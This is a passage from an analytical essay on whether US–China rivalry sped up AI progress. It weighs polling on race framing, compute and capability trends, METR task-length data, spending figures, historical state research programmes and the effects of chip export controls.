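The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that, on average, people weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and cooperating. The answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. The three articles shown to respondents changed these views little, except that the one quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Even that result could be due to chance, because three articles and two policies gave six chances of an effect, and at the usual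 5 per cent threshold there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would appear by luck. Hawking's article also carried much the same warning as the one quoting Musk but had no clear effect.

The nationalist article did not noticeably raise support for investment. This is only weak evidence against the idea that race framing makes people want faster development, because the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment can't show what people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race. Newer experiments on the same question are scarce. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China, but it tested which kinds of AI regulation people prefer.

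### What Americans tell pollsters

In a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll of Americans, most respondents wanted AI developed more slowly but not stopped, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). These views are compatible if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead, or if China slows down too.

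Support for restraint depends heavily on which drawbacks are mentioned in the question. The AP-NORC poll of late September covered the pace of development without mention of a rival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. In another September poll, the question included slower development as a drawback but still no rival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development" (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

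*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. But hardly anyone opposes being careful, and voters could choose the careful approach without accepting that America might lose its lead as a result.

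A Politico poll in September 2026 made that drawback explicit. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the figures as 48 per cent for a pause, 31 per cent for carrying on and 22 per cent undecided. Support for restraint was about 30 points lower than in the Fox poll. The difference in wording can't be the only reason, since Fox interviewed registered voters nine months earlier and almost all of them picked a side. The Blaze describes the choice without mentioning falling behind, which makes support for a pause look more unconditional than it was.

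*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that when the polling company Change Research asked voters to weigh strict AI rules against America's lead over China, a majority chose the rules. The paper does not give the size of that majority. A year earlier, the company found majorities for both keeping America's lead and stricter rules at home.

Answers to questions about the importance of leading can also be spun. In June 2026, 43 per cent of respondents told Pew that American leadership in developing AI was extremely or very important. Including those who called it "somewhat" important raises the share to 77 per cent. RAND headlined a 2025 survey *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial*, while ArcaMax reports that 37 per cent rated it "critical". The majority in the headline presumably includes people who gave a milder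 answer.

Pew also asked which country was more advanced, and 36 per cent said China while 12 per cent said the United States. The groups most likely to put China ahead were the least concerned about leading, as these figures from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) show:

| Group | China is more advanced | Very or extremely important that America leads |
|---|---|---|
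| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 43% | 34% |

If people wanted to race because they feared losing, the pattern should be the opposite. But group averages can hide what individuals think, and Republicans may be following a president who says that America is ahead and must win.

Support for international action is weaker than support for caution. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 51 per cent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. The question wasn't about a treaty to slow AI down, and a voter could want common rules without wanting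 to limit the pace of development.

### What is known about Chinese opinion

Much less polling of this kind exists in China. One survey asked students at elite Chinese universities whether they would support "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", a proposal from an open letter of March 2023. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that about 43 per cent disagreed, 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent were neutral or unsure. A worldwide pause would have stopped American companies too, so fear of being overtaken doesn't obviously explain the opposition, though some students may have doubted that Americans would comply or thought that a pause would keep China in second place. Students at elite universities are a small and unusual group, but future officials and engineers are likely to come from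 it.

Larger polls of the Chinese public cover views of the United States in general. In the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, respondents thought that Washington was trying to contain China, but they still supported economic cooperation. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) describes a similar mix of suspicion and willingness to cooperate. Neither poll shows that people want China to develop AI faster, though those who think their country is being contained might well support a national AI effort.

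### From race talk to support for speed

Only 8 per cent of Americans say AI is developing too slowly, about a decade after American politicians began to describe it as a race with China. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that slightly under half consider competing with China a highly important aim of AI policy, while about eight in ten say the same of keeping AI under human control. Race framing has evidently not created much public demand for speed. It may do more to weaken support for restraint, since fewer people back a slowdown when a pollster says America could fall behind. A pollster could test this properly by asking a random half of a sample about a slowdown with China mentioned, and the other half the same question without it.

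Voters don't set the pace of AI development. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain, although 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. If race framing speeds up development, it probably does so by persuading the few hundred people who write budgets, grant permits and run AI companies, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

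## Whether progress sped up as rivalry between states grew

If rivalry between states made AI develop faster, measures of AI progress should have risen faster as the rivalry grew. The obvious dates to check are July 2017, when China published its plan; October 2022, when the United States imposed the chip controls; January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and President Trump signed his order on AI "dominance"; and July 2025, when both governments published AI plans. The longest series cover training compute, test scores and the length of the tasks models can finish.

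### Training compute

Epoch AI has estimated the growth of training compute several times, and its most recent work includes the database *Data on AI Models*. The estimates cover different periods and groups of models.

| Period | Models | Growth per year | Dates inside the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2022 | Notable | About 4 times | July 2017 |
| 2010 to May 2024 | Notable and frontier | 4 to 5 times | July 2017, October 2022 |
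| 2010 to September 2025 | Notable | 4.4 times | All four |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | About 5 times (90% interval 4 to 6) | The last three |

None of these periods starts or ends at one of the four dates, so before-and-after comparisons are approximate. The evidence for July 2017 is fairly good because there are several years of data on each side, and Epoch AI describes them all with one growth rate. In a separate analysis of what drove the growth, Epoch got highly similar results whether it started in 2017, 2018 or 2019. If the Chinese plan had sped up growth after a delay, the analyses with later starting years should have shown steeper growth.

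Three large models give a rough check on whether training compute grew faster after the October 2022 controls. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training two months before the controls and released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, the largest run Epoch knew of. By release date, compute grew about 4.5 times a year up to GPT-4 and 4 times a year afterwards. Two models per period are too few to show a slowdown, but they rule out a big jump. If growth had risen to eight times a year after GPT-4, the largest run of mid-2025 would have been about five times the size of Grok 4's.

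It is too early to judge whether progress sped up after the two dates in 2025. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and a model trained there comes out months after that, so most of the effect of a plan from July 2025 would appear in 2027.

Steady growth is good evidence against a sudden effect, but the trend continues only if someone keeps paying for it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a $1 million training run becomes a $1.1 billion run after eight years. If growth in training compute would have slowed to 3 times a year without rivalry, and rivalry kept it at 4.5, the largest models would have 2.25 times as much compute after two years as they would have had otherwise, but the chart would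 still show a straight line.

Epoch's interval for growth, 4 to 6 times a year, is also too wide to reveal a small effect, such as a rise from 4.4 to 5 times a year. If rivalry had caused that rise for three years, developers would have reached a given amount of compute only about three months earlier.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Compute is an input, so the models' capabilities are a better test of whether progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch AI estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. A model gets a high score for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that have no benchmarks in common by using other models that were tested on benchmarks from both sets.

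Epoch built a separate mathematics index in a similar way, and its formula shows the idea. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit better succeeds 73 per cent of the time. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. One point is thus a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

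These are some of the record scores, all by OpenAI models:

| Model | Released | Score | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch revises old scores as new results come in. In a later edition, GPT-4 scores 126.2, which lowers the first rate to 2.2. The steepest stretch ended in December 2024, a month before R1 and Trump's order, and the next stretch was half as steep.

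The July 2025 plans probably did not cause the rise from 11 to 16 points a year after GPT-5. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the record scores of reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 climbs 14 points a year. Extended to Astra's release date, the line gives 165.3, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 162 to 171. Astra scored 167, well inside that interval. The stretch before GPT-5 looks slow mainly because it began with o1, which scored a point and a half above the line.

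The slow first stretch is also misleading, because it came right after a big jump with GPT-4. In an earlier edition of the index, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, so the record rose 7 points in the year up to GPT-4's release and then hardly moved for another year. None of this suggests that progress sped up after the chip controls. The index can't show whether progress sped up after July 2017, since even its extended data start in December 2021.

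### Why the index sped up in 2024

To avoid choosing periods by eye, Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates by computer to find when the trend might have changed. The best fit to the 17 record scores up to December 2025 was a change on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes the last three dates. However, the method allowed only one change, and a search with so few scores after July 2025 could easily have missed a second, smaller one.

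Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, but it dates the speed-up to April 2024, and OpenAI didn't release the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until 12 September, after the whole interval. The estimate is probably too early because Epoch required its two lines to meet. A model with that constraint can't represent a sudden jump, so it approximates one by starting the steeper line too early. Epoch AI's later report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed a jump and found that two separate lines fitted best, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

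Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that DeepSeek used for R1, could explain both the jump and the faster climb. Until 2024, developers had improved models mostly by training bigger ones on more text. They had used little compute for rewarding correct answers or for long reasoning, so they could increase both quickly without waiting for a new data centre. This would also explain how capabilities could improve faster while total training compute stayed on its old trend.

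The pattern across subjects supports this account. Epoch found a speed-up in the main index, in mathematics and in METR's task lengths. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch found no speed-up in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

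A more basic objection to the index is that the modellers' assumptions determine what a point means. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ and points out that going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Twice as many points a year therefore doesn't have to mean that AI became useful twice as fast. This matters less for dating a change, as long as points didn't become easier to gain in 2024.

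### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on software and research tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Epoch looked for a change in METR's data and found that the horizon grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models came out.

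METR extended the series on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3 times a year when it doubles every seven months. But the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 was already near four months, so most of this acceleration came before anyone published a plan in July 2025.

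METR has changed its tasks over time, and in January 2026 it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models on a larger set of tasks, partly because some of the old models were no longer available (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Bias could still distort the trend if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, because their times would make those tasks look too short.

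The series is also limited because all the original tasks were software engineering or research, as METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The November update added work that needs judgment, and models did badly on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

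The horizons look much shorter inside companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas projections from test scores imply many hours. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. OpenAI's own estimates still show quick progress. In *Research acceleration*, it estimates that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. These figures are better than benchmarks for judging how useful AI is, but they start too late to test whether progress sped up at any of the four dates.

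### A second speed-up at Anthropic

The best candidate for a speed-up after July 2025 is at one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there in autumn 2026 and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions properly.

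Although October 2025 is only three months after the two national plans, METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI use accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and adds that other factors probably influenced the first months. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. The two accounts may partly agree, since a company can spend more on experiments and staff without training bigger models any sooner.

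Some of the acceleration was also Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic started the second period three points behind OpenAI, and the best score from any developer rose by only about 15 points a year after GPT-5. METR's own estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes every developer's models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi replies that the trend is hard to see in public models because the newest evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. If he is right, analysts who go by release dates will date the acceleration too late.

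### Who paid

Private companies paid for nearly all of the growth in computing. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports the Financial Times's totals for capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026. The figures for civilian research come from Stanford University's AI Index, and the Pentagon's figures are the requests described earlier.

| Who | What | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies | Capital spending, 2023 | $151 billion |
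| The four companies | Capital spending, 2024 | $246 billion |
| The four companies | Capital spending, 2025 | $410 billion |
| The four companies | Planned capital spending, 2026 | About $725 billion |
| Civilian federal agencies | AI research, fiscal 2023 | $1.8 billion |
| Pentagon | AI request, fiscal 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| Pentagon | Request for autonomous systems and government-owned AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | About $100 billion |

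The four companies' spending in 2025 was more than a hundred times the two earlier federal budgets combined. Using Bloomberg's wider estimate of $5 billion for defence research on AI lowers the ratio to about 60. Some of the private money paid for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing rather than frontier AI. But even if only a tenth went into frontier AI, that would still be about six times the federal total under Bloomberg's estimate.

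Company spending grew 63 per cent in 2024, so the boom was well under way before January 2025. Spending grew 67 per cent in 2025 and, if the plans hold, will grow 77 per cent in 2026. At the 2024 growth rate, it would have reached about $650 billion in 2026, about $70 billion less than planned. Rivalry between states, rising AI sales and higher chip prices could each account for part of the difference.

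If Congress approved the fiscal 2027 request, government spending would become more significant, equal to about a seventh of what the companies plan to spend. But the request can't explain growth that had already happened.

Stargate most resembles a national programme, because the president announced it at the White House. Its money is private, with the partial exception of MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The other first investors were the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, OpenAI and the software company Oracle. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for running the project. They said they would start with $100 billion and reach $500 billion within four years, an average of $125 billion a year, which is less than a third of what the four companies spent in 2025.

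Much of the project's money is borrowed. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe builds the data centres with bank loans. Oracle rents the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. The lenders rely on Oracle's rent, and Oracle relies on payments from OpenAI, which gets its money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. The United States government is not one of the project's announced investors. The only state that invested at the start was the United Arab Emirates, which isn't usually counted as a contestant in the race.

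### Help that costs the state little

Governments also helped in ways that hardly show in a budget. On the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump ordered faster environmental permits for data centres that use more than 100 megawatts, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites to offer to developers. The department has also used emergency powers to keep old coal plants running, which leaves more electricity for data centres and other users. Such measures could matter more than a subsidy. When compute grows 4.4 times a year, a developer that opens its data centre six months earlier has about twice the compute it would otherwise have had by then, provided that chips and power weren't going to delay it anyway.

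The Pentagon's purchases have been smaller than the publicity suggested. It gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts of the same size in July. Together, these contracts equal at most 0.2 per cent of the four technology companies' capital spending that year. A contract can still help a young company win other customers who trust the Pentagon's judgment.

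In April 2025 the administration exempted computers, servers and chips from its new general tariffs, which saved data-centre builders a great deal of money. But the exemption only removed a cost the same government had just created, so it can't have made AI progress faster than it would have been without the tariffs. Separate tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper made buildings and electrical equipment more expensive.

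### Different readings of the same curves

The clearest change in the curves supports the breakthrough explanation, because it came in 2024 after a new training method, not a new national plan. The company-rivalry explanation fits the spending best, because companies supplied the money and had started to increase it before the alarm over DeepSeek. Defenders of the state-rivalry explanation can reply that both depended on politics. Investors may have lent more freely because they expected Washington to protect the industry from regulation and buy its products, and without that confidence the compute trend might have flattened.

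This last argument is hard to refute with a chart, since all three explanations predict the same straight line. Investors' records would be more useful, such as a loan memo in which a bank listed government support as a reason to lend. The curves alone suggest that rivalry between states didn't cause the one large speed-up in public models, but they don't show whether it prevented a slowdown.

Even if progress sped up exactly when rivalry grew, the timing would not show which caused the other, because progress can just as easily produce rivalry. The American alarm of January 2025 followed a year of rapid gains and a Chinese model that nearly equalled o1, and chip controls seem more worthwhile to officials who have just seen what chips can do. A government plan can also affect spending before its date, if companies know it is coming, or years later, when the power stations are finished. There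 is also no group of companies unaffected by the rivalry to use for comparison, because all large developers work in the same world market, with the same chips and much of the same published research.

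## What state programmes and chip controls did to the pace of research

Charts of AI progress have no comparison group, but researchers can sometimes find one when a government starts a programme or bans an export on a known date. They can compare the firms or regions the policy affected with others it did not. They then have to show that both groups would have developed similarly without the policy. This is hard because officials prefer to fund firms and places they expect to do well, and those would probably have grown faster anyway.

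### The race of the 1980s

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would understand spoken instructions, reason like a person and explain their conclusions. Researchers planned to write knowledge as logical rules and have many processors draw deductions from them at once. Given a record of everyone's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a machine could list all the grandparents without a separate program for the task.

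Nobody had built such a computer. Western governments took the announcement seriously because Japanese firms had just caught up with American ones in parts of the chip and computer industries, and many observers credited joint research organised by the ministry. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed.

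| Programme | Years | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 to 1992, with follow-up work until 1995 | More than $400 million | Computers that reason with logical rules |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 to 1993 | $1.0 billion | Machine intelligence, first for military uses |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984 to 1990 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | A more competitive computer and electronics industry |
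| ESPRIT, European Community, first phase | 1984 to 1988 | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), half of it from industry | Joint research by European companies and universities |

The Japanese project produced working parallel computers but no commercial success. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say the goal was to fund basic research for the benefit of the whole world, not to make Japan more competitive. Ray also describes the project as much further from commercial use than the ministry's earlier ones, though the stated goal could still be an excuse made after the failure. If Nakamura and Shibuya are right, foreign governments had copied a method that had worked for catching up with known technology, just as Japan was trying something different.

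Ray had worked on the official evaluation of Alvey. The evaluators found that the programme had broadened British research and created links between companies and universities. But Britain's information technology industry became less competitive while Alvey was running, and major firms came under foreign ownership. Alvey might still have slowed the decline, but the evaluators could not compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. Before it, he writes, European companies and universities had very little contact, even within one country.

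### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, conceived the American programme because he thought new chips, new computer designs and AI software were ready to be combined. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan to spend about $600 million in the first five years and to "pull" the research along with three demanding applications: a driverless military vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help command an aircraft-carrier group.

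The plan's executive summary cites larger enemy forces and recent technical advances, and doesn't mention Japan. But Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, found that Japan's project alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did, and that researchers used the project to get more money. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, so it is at least not the agency's own version of events.

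DARPA spent ten years and a billion dollars without achieving machine intelligence. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the 1983 goals, but computer vision fell short, so the driverless vehicle could not do what DARPA had promised and the agency cancelled it. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, never became the general-purpose tool that Kahn wanted, although the navy got two useful planning systems. Software for loading military transport was reportedly so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything the programme had spent on AI.

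DARPA had more success with computers that used thousands of processors, but customers found them hard to program, and Thinking Machines, the best-known manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Neural networks, an approach modelled on brain cells, attracted interest in the late 1980s but lost favour before the programme ended. Frontier AI later grew out of them, so a more determined national effort might have spent more on the wrong method.

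Rivalry with the Soviet Union also took money away from AI, which had to compete with other projects for funding. When Congress forced budget cuts in the mid-1980s, President Reagan protected his missile-defence programme, and Strategic Computing bore a disproportionate share of the cuts.

Roland and Shiman report that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. They credit several government programmes and private firms. They also note that some of the programme's supporters thought Japan had been on the wrong path from the start.

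This is the best example of a race without a working breakthrough. A rival's announcement was enough to start national programmes, which supports the state-rivalry explanation of how such efforts begin, but the programmes did not produce machine intelligence on schedule. The money helped most where researchers already had methods that improved with more work. The case is therefore an uncertain guide to the 2020s, when developers had a method that reliably improved with more computing power, so extra money could buy more progress.

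### The space race

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) studies a mobilisation that reached its goal, the US effort to land people on the Moon. NASA's budget grew from 0.9 per cent of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966, and the number of people working for its contractors rose from about 30,000 in 1960 to 377,000 in 1965. But NASA chose firms that were already good at what it needed, so a simple comparison of firms with and without contracts would credit NASA with growth that would have happened anyway.

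To get around this problem, the economists treated the CIA's declassified reports on Soviet space technology as a list of what any country needed to reach space, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. This showed which industries in which counties had the right skills before the race began. They then compared how those industries and others grew between 1947 and 1992. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the race.

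Industries with space skills grew by an extra 35 to 50 per cent, but they did not become more productive, and neighbouring industries had no measurable gains. Each dollar of NASA spending added only about 30 cents of output, according to an interview with the two economists in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Kantor, one of the two, said the space race had sped up the development of existing ideas and had not necessarily produced new ones.

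The 30-cent estimate calls for some caution. The same economists had estimated $1.60 per dollar in the working paper, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), so the result depends heavily on the method. They also left out universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing, where some of the benefits may have appeared.

The study measures economic growth, not how soon astronauts reached the Moon. NASA met the deadline President Kennedy set in 1961 with months to spare, and it would very likely have missed it on a normal budget. The space race therefore suggests that a state can reach a defined engineering goal sooner by spending more, even if the rest of the economy gains little. AGI is less clearly defined, and nobody knows which of the remaining problems need new ideas and which need only more computing power.

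Private spending also makes the comparison harder. At its peak, NASA received a little over 0.7 per cent of national income. The same share of today's American economy would be roughly $210 billion a year, less than a third of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend on data centres and other investment in 2026. A government that added that much would compete with those companies for the same chips, power stations and engineers, so some of its money would only raise prices. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the increase in American federal research spending had gone to higher pay for scientists and engineers.

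### Wartime and defence research

The evidence from the Second World War is more favourable. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicine and many other wartime problems. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the inventions the office funded and compared places and technologies that received more of its money with those that received less. The places that received more grew into centres of innovation, with more high-tech firms and jobs, and the effect lasted at least until the 1970s.

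The wartime office, like NASA, preferred proven researchers, and Cold War money later went to many of the same places, so the war probably doesn't explain all of the lasting effect. Still, the contrast with the space race is plausible, because in 1940 American research had few established centres in fields such as microwave electronics, and a large contract could create one. Frontier AI already has such centres, above all around San Francisco, so a new programme there would be less likely to change where research happens or to start a field that wouldn't otherwise exist. A country with few AI laboratories might gain more from one.

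Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War* that public funding led firms to spend more on their own research, rather than let the government pay for work they would have done anyway. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms. Governments and firms both often fund research that looks promising, so the economists needed changes in public funding that were unrelated to an industry's prospects. They used defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars and elections. If aircraft makers usually receive a fifth of a country's defence research money and the total rises by $1 billion, one can predict an extra $200 million for them, whatever is happening in aircraft design.

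On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led firms to increase their own research by 5 to 6 per cent, and productivity also rose. The main weakness of this estimate is that a country preparing for war also buys more weapons, so firms may have done the extra research to win those sales rather than because of the grants.

These percentages can't simply be applied to frontier AI, because the estimate comes from industries where the state pays for a much larger share of research. A 10 per cent increase in a public research budget of $5 billion is $500 million. If that increase led the four largest technology companies to raise their 2025 investment of $410 billion by 5 per cent, it would have produced more than $20 billion of private spending, which is not believable.

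Moretti and colleagues also found that government research money in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. Foreign firms may have learned from the results, or feared being left behind. In either case, a government that funds research to pull ahead of a rival will also speed up research at some of the rival's firms.

### Chinese contracts, data and venture funds

The most careful studies of Chinese state support for AI are about facial recognition, which the police buy in large quantities. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, with several co-authors, have written a series of papers on it and on state investment funds. A police contract gives a firm money and can also give it surveillance video to train its software. To separate the effects of the two, the economists compared contracts from police departments with many cameras to contracts from departments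 with few.

| Paper | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) | Firms with video-rich and video-poor contracts, before and after they won them | More video led to more new software, including software for commercial customers | The number of new programs says little about their quality |
| *AI-tocracy* (2023), with Andrew Kao | Places with more and less unrest, partly using the weather as a source of chance variation | Unrest led the police to buy more AI, and the suppliers then innovated more and were more likely to export | Unrest may affect local firms in other ways |
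| *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), with Wenwei Peng | Firms backed by state funds and by private funds | State funds chose firms with weaker records, which then grew faster, and private investors often followed | Weak firms can grow quickly just because they start small |

The papers make a good case that the Chinese state sped up one branch of AI. Local police bought the software to control unrest, and its commercial uses were a by-product, so rivalry with America doesn't seem to have been the main reason. So a state can speed up AI for purely domestic reasons, and an observer abroad could easily mistake this for racing.

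The result about data does not apply well to frontier AI. Language models are trained mostly on text and code that companies can collect themselves, and police video is of little use for training them. The result about venture funds may apply better, because a laboratory that needs chips can buy them with money from any source. However, the state funds spread their investments more widely across the country than private funds did, which may help AI reach poorer provinces but is a poor way to build one very large computing cluster.

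### What the chip controls restricted

American chip controls were meant to slow China down. The rules of October 2022 stopped American companies from selling China the chips most useful for AI. They also restricted the equipment and software China could use to make such chips itself, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. The United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the other essential chipmaking machines, to add their own restrictions in 2023.

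The original rule covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data, so Nvidia could make a legal version of a banned chip by slowing only its connection to other chips. The A100 could exchange 600 gigabytes a second, and the A800, which Nvidia made for China, could exchange 400. The H800 was a similar modification of the H100. Most later changes to the rule closed such loopholes or created new ones.

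| Date | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on fast chips with fast connections, and on chip-making tools | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | Limits on calculating power, whatever the connection speed | Nvidia loses the A800 and H800, and designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on more chip-making tools and on the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers find it harder to replace Nvidia |
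| January 2025 | Three tiers of countries with different access to chips, and a ban on sending the parameters of closed models to adversaries | The Trump administration drops the rule in May |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stop until the administration allows them again in the summer |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | China can buy a much better chip than the H20 |

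*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the aim of the chip controls as keeping adversaries from getting the chips needed for massive training runs. That aim explains why the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, remained legal for so long. A model writing an answer must reread its parameters from memory for each new word fragment, so fast memory matters more at that stage than fast calculation. Reasoning models write very long answers, both in use and during part of their training, which made the H20 more valuable than the officials who drew up the 2023 limit probably expected.

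### Did the controls slow China?

A good test would compare Chinese developers who lost access to chips with similar developers who kept it, but no such comparison group exists because the rules applied to all of China on the same day. American developers are a poor comparison because they had more money and chips to begin with.

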